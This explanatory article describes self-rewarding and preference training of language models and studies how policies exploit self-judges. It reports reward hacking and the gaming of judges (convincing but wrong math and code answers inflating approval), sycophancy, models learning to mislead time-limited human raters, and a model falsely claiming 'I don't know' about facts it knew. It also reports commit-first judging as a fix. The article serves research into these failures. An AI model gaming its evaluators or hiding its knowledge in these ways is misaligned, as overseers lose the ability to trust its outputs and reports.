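# Honesty and reward exploitation in iterative self-rewarding and online preference training

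## How a model is trained on its own judgments, round after round

A language model first learns to write by predicting large amounts of text. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit its users. Much of this later training uses comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers update the model's weights to make that answer more probable. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models instead. In some methods, the model being trained compares its own answers.

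In each round of training, the model writes a batch of answers, a judge scores them, and the model learns from the scores. The updated model then writes the next batch. The model that writes the answers is called the policy, and the training is self-rewarding when the policy is also the judge. In this loop, the policy learns which answers are good or bad only from the judge's scores, so we can expect its answers to become truer only if true answers tend to score higher.

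### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

This training uses preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The older way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the pairs to fit a reward model that gives any answer a numerical score, then train the policy to earn high scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model. DPO is also lighter to run, with two models in memory during training compared with four for RLHF, according to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

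The derivation starts from the same aim as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a starting model, called the reference. The best policy for that aim has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives an expression with two parts: the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the second part cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which training pushes down:

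$$
L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\Big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred (winning) answer and y_l the rejected (losing) one. The term π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with its current weights θ, gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the frozen reference. The ratio ρ(y) is the first divided by the second, so it measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The number β sets how firmly the loss ties the policy to the reference; a larger β keeps it closer. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the modeled probability that the winner beats the loser.

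At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the winner's log-probability by 5 and lowers the loser's by 5. With β at 0.1, the quantity in the large brackets becomes 1, σ gives 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31. The factor that scales the pair's gradient also falls, from 0.50 to 0.27, because the update gives most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

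This formula uses only the order of the judge's scores. A pair where the winner scored 5 and the loser 1 counts the same as a pair scored 3.7 and 3.3, though a noisy judge could easily have ordered the second pair the other way. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to such noise because the policy can overfit to the particular pairs it is trained on.

They also report that DPO on a fixed set of pairs does worse than methods that keep collecting fresh answers from the current policy, which is the main technical reason for working in rounds. A common choice is then to reset the reference each time. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical treatment, sets the reference for each round equal to the policy that begins it. Under that choice β limits how far the policy moves in one round, and nothing in the loss ties the model of round five to the model of round one. (The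 self-reward in that theory is the log-probability the model gives to its own answer, so its guarantees do not carry over to a judge that scores from a written rubric.)

### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and sycophancy

An answer is truthful if what it states is true. It is honest if it states what the model considers most probable, the definition used by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A model that learned from an out-of-date atlas and names a country's old capital is honest but wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. Both comparisons require a way to find out what the model believes. Without one, honesty is "operationally undefined", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).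 Truthfulness is easier to measure because an answer key is enough.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a stance that the user has stated or implied, even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment.

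Preference training can damage calibration even with correct labels. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates good answers, with DPO on the same data and the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning left the model well calibrated, while DPO made its calibration worse. A bad judge cannot have been the cause, because the preferred answers were the correct training labels. But the rejected answers were rather artificial (random wrong options or an empty string), so real pairs might give different results.

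Shapira and colleagues prove that training against a fixed reward increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing with a false belief is positively correlated with high reward among the answers the policy already writes. If training changes the policy only slightly, the condition is that agreeing answers get higher reward on average than correcting ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three openly documented model families through their training stages and found that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training in a secondary role. The two results are compatible because preference training amplifies sycophancy that is already there, by an amount that depends on the reward.

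The proof relies on little that is specific to sycophancy, so the same condition holds for any feature of an answer, including its length, its confident tone or a false claim in it. The condition also implies that a feature the policy never shows cannot grow, which is somewhat reassuring about rare errors but not about common ones.

Friedl and colleagues show that if a judge makes mistakes during training in a pattern the policy can learn, a sufficiently capable policy ends up giving the answers the judge believes, whatever the policy itself believes. Their result assumes an idealized policy that does as well as possible under every change of circumstances. No real model does, but training should push real models in the same direction.

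### The procedure of Self-Rewarding Language Models

Self-rewarding training takes its name from a method that Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They started with the Llama 2 70B model that Meta had released without instruction training, and called it M0.

The loop starts with human data. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 highly ranked English examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, to teach the model to follow instructions. They added 1,630 examples of judging answers. Open Assistant has several human answers to the same prompt, ranked by people, but no written verdicts. The researchers therefore had a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 examples write verdicts and scores, and kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They then produced M1 by supervised fine-tuning on both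 sets.

In a variant trained without the judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the right format, and when it did give one, the score was usually 4. Tied answers are useless for training, so this variant yielded only 541 pairs in its first round.

Each round then began with new prompts. In the main experiments, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote these in imitation of eight examples, so the policy did not write its own prompts. The policy sampled four answers to each prompt, then acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric. Because such scores vary between attempts, it scored each answer three times, and the researchers used the average. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. If the two averages were equal, the researchers discarded the pair. DPO on the resulting 3,964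 pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and judged its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs, and DPO on those produced M3.

The researchers used Claude 2, a model from another company, to help decide when to stop each round of DPO. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers with the previous one's on 253 validation prompts, so the training did not rely only on the model's own judgments.

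Rejected answers were also essential. When Yuan and colleagues instead added 11,254 perfect-scoring answers to the supervised data, without rejected answers for contrast, the model did no better than the supervised baseline (29% wins against 30%).

### What the judge gives points for

The judge's prompt describes five points that add up. An answer earns:

1. one point if it is relevant and gives some information related to the question, even if it is incomplete or partly beside the point;
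2. another if it deals with a substantial part of the question without fully resolving it;
3. a third if it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way;
4. a fourth if it is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, direct, comprehensive, well organized and helpful;
5. a fifth if it fits the question perfectly, has nothing extraneous in it, reflects expert knowledge, and is engaging and insightful.

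None of the five criteria covers whether the answer is true. "Expert knowledge" comes closest, but the judge has no reference answer, so it has to rely on how the text looks and what the model knows. The prompt also mentions using knowledge from web search, an instruction left over from an earlier paper, but the model could not search the web, according to a footnote.

A judge with this rubric may still give a lower score for a claim it can identify as false, because a 70-billion-parameter model has learned many facts and a wrong answer is hardly useful. But the rubric does not ensure this, and the wording of a rubric has large effects. The supervised baseline agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt, but on only 26.6% with a different five-point prompt that described the scores as a choice among quality levels.

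Here is one prompt taken through a round. The prompt, the answers and the scores are all invented.

A user who lives at 3,600 meters asks whether to boil eggs for more or less time than the recipe says. The policy samples four answers:

| Invented answer | True? | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Two sentences. More time, because water boils at about 88 °C up there. | Yes | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
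| B: Five tidy paragraphs with a timing chart. Less time, because water boils sooner in thin air. | No | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| C: More time, with a long detour about air pressure. | Yes | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| D: A list of the nutrients in eggs. | Does not answer | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 |

B has the highest average score and D the lowest, so they form the pair. DPO makes B more probable and D less probable. The pair leaves out both correct answers. If the model had not generated D, A would have had the lowest score, and the update would have made a true answer less probable and a false one more probable. Only an experiment can show whether a real judge would make this mistake with B, but if it does, no later step in the round will catch it.

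### Results of the run

M1 was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the effect of self-rewarding shows in the changes from M1 to M3, over two rounds. The win rate in the table is the share of 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test, on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Agreement is how often the model, as judge, put a pair of human-written answers in the same order as human raters did. Natural Questions tests factual recall, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

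| Results from Yuan and colleagues | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Natural Questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| MMLU | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

(The paper prints the lengths without a unit. Characters are what AlpacaEval counts.)

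The win rate doubled. To see whether people would agree with GPT-4, the researchers ran a small blind evaluation on 50 prompts. Three of them compared each pair of answers, one from M1, M2 or M3 and one from the supervised baseline, and the majority decided. Later models won by larger margins, in line with the automatic results. This supports GPT-4's judgments, but only modestly, because the raters were the paper's own authors and a blind comparison does not include checking the answers' facts.

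Answers also became 2.3 times as long, and evaluators tend to favor longer answers. The win rates here are not corrected for length, so longer answers may explain some unknown part of the doubling in win rate.

Yuan and colleagues describe performance on benchmarks with answer keys as roughly maintained, and suggest that the training prompts had little to do with the skills these benchmarks test. That description is fair when M3 is compared with the base model, and M3 still scores well above it on Natural Questions (31.9% against 25.3%). It is less fair when M3 is compared with M1. Of the nine benchmarks in the paper's full results, scores fell on seven in both self-rewarding rounds, stayed flat on MMLU and rose slightly on one.

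It is hard to say how much of this decline is lost knowledge. Several of the nine benchmarks test which of the given endings a model finds most probable, which is quite unlike writing an answer. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so a model that has become wordy may lose points while still knowing the answer. The paper also gives no error bars. Still, the win rate can't be read as a gain in truthfulness, because the model with twice the win rate scored lower on the one test of plain factual recall.

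In the paper's limitations section, the researchers call their findings preliminary, note that the answers grew longer, and say they did not yet understand whether, or under what circumstances, "reward-hacking" can happen in this framework. Reward hacking here means that the judge's scores rise because of features that the judge rewards but that don't make the answers better. The researchers also note that one language model supplied the training reward and another did much of the final grading, which might call for closer analysis than they gave.

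### The hope that a better writer becomes a better judge

A policy trained against a fixed reward model can improve beyond what that model can judge well. Self-rewarding training offers a way around this by having the policy judge its own answers. Judging is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging. It would then produce better preference pairs for the next round, which would further improve its answers. Yuan and colleagues call this a virtuous circle, though they expect it to level off in practice.

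Their own figures support the idea weakly. Agreement with human rankings rose by three points over the two rounds, even though the new data had almost no judging examples in it. The seed examples had raised it much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%, before any self-rewarding began. A stricter measure, how often an answer with a perfect score was also the one that people ranked first, rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. All these figures are for answers that people wrote. In the loop, the judge scores the policy's answers, which by M3 were long and polished in a way that the Open Assistant answers may not have been. A judge could therefore get better at scoring human-written answers while getting worse at scoring the policy's.

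In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's judgments of its own latest answers with GPT-5's after each round, and also had GPT-5 grade the answers. In ordinary runs on safety prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds, and its agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. With the same training recipe, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its agreement fell from 71.8% to 44.4%.

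So the two skills do move together, and both can get worse. Zhu and colleagues propose that this happens because the writer and judge share one set of weights, so every update to the writer also changes the judge. In their account, the change helps the judge if the two roles need similar changes and harms it if bad labels have pushed the update in the wrong direction.

A control experiment supports this. The researchers flipped some of the 8B model's correct verdicts, so that its agreement with GPT-5 started at 72.1%, and ran two versions of the loop with the same first update. By the third round, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points when the policy kept judging itself, compared with 0.1 when the original judge stayed frozen. The bad labels did harm in both versions, but the harm compounded only when the policy judged itself. These experiments concern safe answers and a GPT-5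 grader, so they are not direct evidence about factual truth. They do suggest checking the judge on the policy's current answers before the first round and after each one.

Improving the model's judging style also does not correct its false beliefs. If the model believes something false, it may well write it as policy and approve it as judge. A self-judge that scored purely on its own beliefs could make the model more honest, since it would reward saying what the model takes to be true, but it could not correct the beliefs that are false. Misplaced confidence may make this worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. Yuan and colleagues' prompt presents the answer as a text to review, which may weaken the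 effect.

### Four kinds of judge

Self-judging is one of four ways to score a model's answers during training, all covered in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The most common alternative is a fixed external judge, either a reward model fitted to human preferences or a separate language model with a rubric. Its weights do not change, so its standards cannot drift, but the policy may start to write answers unlike any the judge was built to score. In self-rewarding training, the policy judges its own answers, so the judge and the policy share weights and errors. A third method trains a separate judge alongside the policy so that the judge can adapt to new kinds of answers. The fourth uses no judge model. The policy answers the same question many times, and its most frequent answer counts as correct.

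The last of these works only where answers are short enough to match against each other, as in mathematics. It also treats agreement as evidence, and Yang and colleagues warn that rewards from agreement or confidence can reinforce mistakes shared by the model's samples. An external judge from another model family may make different mistakes, though this may be less likely if the two models were trained on much the same text.

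## Testing whether the judge rewards true answers or convincing ones

To test whether a judge rewards true answers, a developer needs questions with known answers. The policy answers them, the judge accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the answer key, and a program then compares the policy's answers with the key. This is a held-out truth check, provided that the developer never uses the results in training.

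The judge's approval can rise because answers improve or because errors become more convincing. The check gives two figures that help distinguish these cases. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the judge–truth gap is the share of all answers it accepts minus the share that are correct.

### Why a judge without the answer scores plausibility

A judge with the answer key only needs to compare an answer with it, but without the key the judge must either solve the problem or estimate from the text whether the answer is probably right. Estimating takes far less work, and an ordinary judging prompt does not force the model to do more. The estimate has some value, since clear working and precise figures probably accompany correct answers more often than wrong ones, but it measures how plausible the answer looks.

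A judge can grade answers wrongly even when it can solve the problem itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes GPT-4 misgrading answers to basic math problems that it solved when asked separately, because the answers in the prompt misled it.

Much stronger models still have the weakness. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, with correct answers that a program computed from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 4,530 answers, and 20.4% of them were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers when it was given the correct ones, and 11.1% when it saw only the question and the answer being judged. Without the correct answers, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers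 from a system that could query the database, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched text.

Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B, which was in effect judging its own answers, accepted 45.7% of the wrong ones. It gave the top rank to the system that had no documents to consult, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct. These questions are an extreme case because many require a count or a median over a large set of papers. No judge could work that out from the question alone, so Qwen3-14B had to rely almost entirely on plausibility.

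Those answers had not been optimized to please a judge. Training selects for the judge's approval, so a convincing error can become the preferred answer, as in the egg example. Over many pairs, the policy can learn whatever separates accepted errors from rejected ones, making the judge's approval weaker evidence of truth than it was before training.

### Earlier signs in essays, stories and code

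In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found that a judge's scores diverged from human scores without any training. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge of college application essays, rewriting each one five times using its own feedback. The judge's scores rose and then leveled off, while human scores fell in the last rewrite. When a copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The divergence was also smaller with GPT-4. Essays have no answer key, so this experiment is about quality rather than truth.

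Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used both an answer key and human judges. They trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to evaluate each answer. People approved more answers after the training, but correctness barely rose. On the stories, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

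Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and disputed how realistic this was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that the reward model was never given the story, and that the policy was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer policy and giving both models the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of exploitation. Accuracy stayed near chance when they used the newer policy but cut the story as in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

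*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team that people with little time cannot check long documents either, so a judge without access to the story is realistic. The original effects are probably inflated, but both sets of results make sense if the judge's access to the facts is what matters, because a judge that cannot check an answer can reward little except persuasiveness.

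### A self-judging loop with a hidden answer key

Those experiments used a separate reward model or no training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou trained a model on its own judgments of its answers while also checking whether those answers were true.

The questions came from GSM8K, where each answer is a single whole number that a program can check against the key. The policies were Qwen3 models, mainly the one with 4 billion parameters. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then read the question, the final number and the working, and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Answers that scored at least 0.5 were accepted. Each preference pair for DPO set an accepted answer against a rejected one. Zhou then ran the truth check on 1,319 test questions outside the training set.

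Unlike Yuan and colleagues' rubric, this judge's prompt was explicitly about correctness. The judge had to give 1.0 for a right final answer and 0.0 for a wrong one, and to "solve the problem independently" when it had no answer key. Its failure therefore did not come from instructions to reward style. However, it had little room to work through problems, because Zhou capped its output at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

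Zhou also suppressed the policy's reasoning by switching off the model's thinking mode and requiring it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working, in a fixed format. The instruction lists the final answer before the trace, so the model probably wrote a number first and justified it afterwards. This is why a model that solves 93% of these problems when it can reason got only about 21% right here.

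Averaged over three runs, training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In a longer experiment of five rounds, acceptance held near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat. A developer who looked only at the judge's approval would have concluded that the model was almost always right, even though about four in five of its answers were wrong.

### The arithmetic of the judge–truth gap

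Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate) and f the false-positive rate. The acceptance rate A adds up the correct answers that pass and the wrong answers that pass:

$$
A = a\,t + (1-a)\,f
$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$
A - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)
$$

The gap reaches its maximum, 1 − a, when the judge accepts every answer, so that f and t both equal 1. A policy that is right 95% of the time can therefore have a gap of at most 0.05, however bad its judge is, while a policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 0.80.

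Before training, the 4-billion-parameter policy was right on 20.9% of the test questions. Its judge accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones:

$$
0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.716
$$

The gap was therefore already 0.507 before any update. After training, acceptance was 0.94 and accuracy was 0.20, so the gap was 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.80 possible at that accuracy. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, those would account for only 0.20 of the 0.94. The other 0.74 must come from the 0.80 of answers that were wrong, so the judge accepted at least 92% of wrong answers.

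The figures from before training also help explain why accuracy did not move. About 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong (0.515 out of 0.716), as were about 97% of those it rejected. If we treat the two answers in a pair as independent draws, which is only roughly right because they answer the same question, about 70% of the pairs contain two wrong answers. The policy can learn from these pairs only what makes a wrong answer acceptable to the judge. Another 27% of pairs prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and about 2% do the reverse.

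So the judge still preferred the correct answer by a wide margin in pairs where only one answer was correct, but the policy could not use this signal to improve. When Zhou rewarded the policy with the answer key instead of the judge, acceptance no longer inflated, but accuracy did not rise either, because the policy had little capacity to do better with its reasoning suppressed. In this experiment, then, training against the judge mostly made its approval a worse measure of progress, and lowered the accuracy of the answers only slightly, if at all.

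A small gap between judged and true accuracy does not prove that a judge is good, because wrongly accepted answers can offset wrongly rejected ones. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 with retrieved passages but no answer key reported 20.8% accuracy, almost exactly the true 20.4%, but it accepted 8.9% of the wrong answers and rejected 33.2% of the correct ones. Any report of a truth check should therefore include the false-positive rate alongside the gap.

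### Estimating the risk before training

A developer can run the truth check on the untrained model to get an early warning. The product (1 − a) × f is the share of all answers that are wrong but still pass the judge, which are the errors the first round could reward. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, it was 0.515. Zhou also computed a risk score in advance, and it correctly predicted a weaker effect in a partial repeat with Llama-3.1-8B.

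But a judge that is fairly strict at the start may not stay strict. Zhou repeated the loop with four sizes of Qwen3 and ran the check on 128 questions, which were slightly easier than the full test set:

| Policy and judge | Accuracy before | False-positive rate before | Acceptance after | Accuracy after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.159 | 0.635 |
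| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.652 | 0.909 | 0.299 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.951 | 0.331 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 | 0.608 | 0.922 | 0.391 | 0.531 |

The 8-billion-parameter model began with the lowest false-positive rate of the four and had the smallest product (0.30), but it ended with one of the larger gaps. The initial error rate, 1 − a, was a better predictor of each model's final gap. Four models and 128 questions are too few to settle this, but a low false-positive rate before training is clearly weak reassurance when the policy is often wrong.

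### Errors that convince other judges too

To test whether the policy had found a quirk of one particular judge, Zhou gave the trained policy's answers to judges from two other model families, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They accepted many of the same errors. In 255 cases, all three judges accepted the policy's answer after training but had not all accepted its answer before. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

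Requiring a unanimous vote from all three judges did not solve the problem. Zhou's panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed 47% in that one run. The strictest judge alone passed 57%, so adding the other two barely helped. Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that it accepted from 41% to 73%.

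The test questions were new to the policy, so what it learned must have been fairly general. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In 814 training runs on short factual questions, it found that a model mostly memorizes rewarded wrong answers one question at a time. On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions only 3 points more often.

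They also found an exception for the form of an answer. Policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy has little room to vary the form of a bare fact, such as the name of a capital, but much more room in a math answer with written working. The two studies would therefore be consistent if Zhou's policy had learned a convincing way to present its errors. This explanation is a guess, because neither study isolates the features that raised the judges' scores.

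### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

The large gap depends on a policy that is usually wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. This is roughly what we should expect from the bound, because a policy that reasons makes fewer errors. Most developers let their models reason, so the jump to 0.94 is best read as a stress test.

The problem returns on hard tasks, even with reasoning. In an experiment with no training, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 reasoned solutions to each of 120 recent programming problems and kept the one its own judge scored highest. The gap was 0.20 with one solution per problem and 0.588 with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests hardly changed (27% and 29%).

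The strong evidence that training exploits the judge comes from mathematics and code. Training did not exploit the judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This was the only direct test on such questions, so the result may not extend to factual answers.

The effect also varies between runs of the same recipe. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two did not. In the inflated runs, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, and the share of outputs that hit the length limit rose from 0.14 to at least 0.40. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the five. The first run, measured on the full test set, ended with acceptance of 0.804 and accuracy of 0.189, a gap of 0.615. One run without inflation is therefore poor evidence that a recipe is safe, and each new run should be checked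 separately.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou nearly eliminated the false positives by requiring the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, which stayed in the prompt. The loop then accepted the candidate only if the two answers matched. This is usually called commit-first judging.

When the judge was told only to work the problem out and reject when uncertain, its false-positive rate was 0.719. With the commit-first rule, the same model's rate was 0.012, and its own answer was correct 97% of the time. Hiding the candidate gave about the same result. Under this rule, a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot be much higher than its own error rate, which was 7%, and is usually lower because two wrong solutions often give different numbers. The earlier rate of 0.719 is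 about ten times that error rate, so the judge told to work the problem out was evidently not doing so independently.

The rule also works as a training reward. Zhou repeated the loop with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. On the same questions, the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Accuracy again stayed flat. In the Gemma version, the solving judge was a Qwen3-4B model with reasoning enabled and a limit of 2,048 output tokens, while the ordinary judge's limit was 256. Some of the improvement there may come from the extra room for reasoning.

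*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* proposed an earlier version of this idea, in which the judge's own answer is generated separately and then shown to it as a reference. The judge still gives the verdict in that version, whereas under Zhou's rule the verdict depends only on whether the two answers match.

Commit-first judging requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers, and a judge that can solve the task itself. It does not directly apply to most of the open-ended prompts used in self-rewarding training, because two good explanations of how to boil eggs at high altitude, for example, will differ in wording. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227. It increased the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.588 to 0.637, because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong.

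Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence in *No Free Labels*, which compared model judges with finance professionals. When GPT-4o judged with its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.86 to 0.16 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on questions it had gotten wrong. A judge given a wrong reference may reject correct answers that disagree with it, which can be as harmful as having no reference.

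In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the commit-first rule with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, and a search kept those that scored best on visible tests and with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge number ranges that touch or overlap. With a popular judging tool set up as its documentation recommends, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. Under the commit-first rule, the number of programs that scored well but failed hidden tests fell to zero in both runs.

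On a second task, reading durations written as text, the rule increased the number of well-scored but faulty programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input. In one run, the programs ended up exactly as correct as that solution, scoring 0.667 on the hidden tests, while the evaluator scored them 0.99.

Gozel also found a way to predict this for pennies, by having the judge attempt each task a few times and grading its attempts with the hidden tests. Opus 4.8 solved the range task in one attempt out of three. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three, and as an ordinary judge it accepted only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Neither model solved the duration task even once. The experiment covers only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses evaluators, but the results fit the reasoning above.

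Few developers seem to use the rule so far. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations in widely used evaluation software, and none included it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, the approach that left Zhou's false-positive rate at 0.719.

### What the verdicts show about honesty

The judge in Zhou's loop could solve 93% of the problems but still approved most of the wrong answers to them. This looks like dishonesty, because the model approved numbers that its own solution would have contradicted.

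However, the verdict was dishonest only if the model already had the right answer in some usable sense, and the evidence does not show that it did. The model could write at most 256 tokens and had been given a plausible answer. When Zhou made it produce its own answer first, the false approvals almost vanished, although it had no new reason to be honest. The simplest explanation is that it had not worked out the problem before giving its verdict. The experiment does show that a model's approval of an answer does not reliably predict what the same model would conclude by solving the problem. A self-judge therefore cannot be relied on to reward honesty in the policy, even when the two share all their weights.

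The effect on the policy is a little more troubling. It had only about a one-in-five chance of being right, and an honest answer would have expressed that doubt, but training rewarded whatever made its guesses acceptable. Nothing in the reward favored admitting uncertainty. Zhou did not measure how much confidence the answers expressed, so we can't say how far they overstated it.

Yue and Vance let their models answer "I don't know", and the result was a clearer failure of honesty. A model earned full reward for an answer the judge accepted, half for "I don't know" and nothing for a rejected answer. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states in the training set. After training, Llama-3.1-8B replied "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before, including the capital of the Roman Empire. When the researchers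 blocked that phrase, the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

The model still had the knowledge but had learned to deny it. Its overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" did not reveal this, because it answered more questions of other kinds. If a model may decline to answer, a truth check should therefore include questions it answered correctly before training, group them by topic, and count how many it now refuses.

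## Choosing a judge that is harder to exploit

Developers still depend on a judge's opinion of the text where commit-first judging does not apply, as with most advice, essays and stories. They can choose a larger judge, let it reason before it scores, show it the correct answers to a few questions, or train a critic to argue against each answer. Each option slowed or prevented some exploitation in at least one experiment, though much of the evidence again comes from mathematics.

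Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of DPO. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Unlike DPO, GRPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

### Judge strength and distance from the policy

A policy improves over several rounds, but a fixed judge does not. If exploitation depends on how much better the judge is than the policy, a judge that works in round one may fail by round five. If it depends only on how good the judge is, the same judge should keep working.

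Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested which matters more by training two small policies against eight frozen judges, in 12 combinations, on GSM8K. The judges were given the question and the solution but not the answer key, and replied yes or no without reasoning. Wang measured each judge's strength before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Each judge's threshold was the score at which it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

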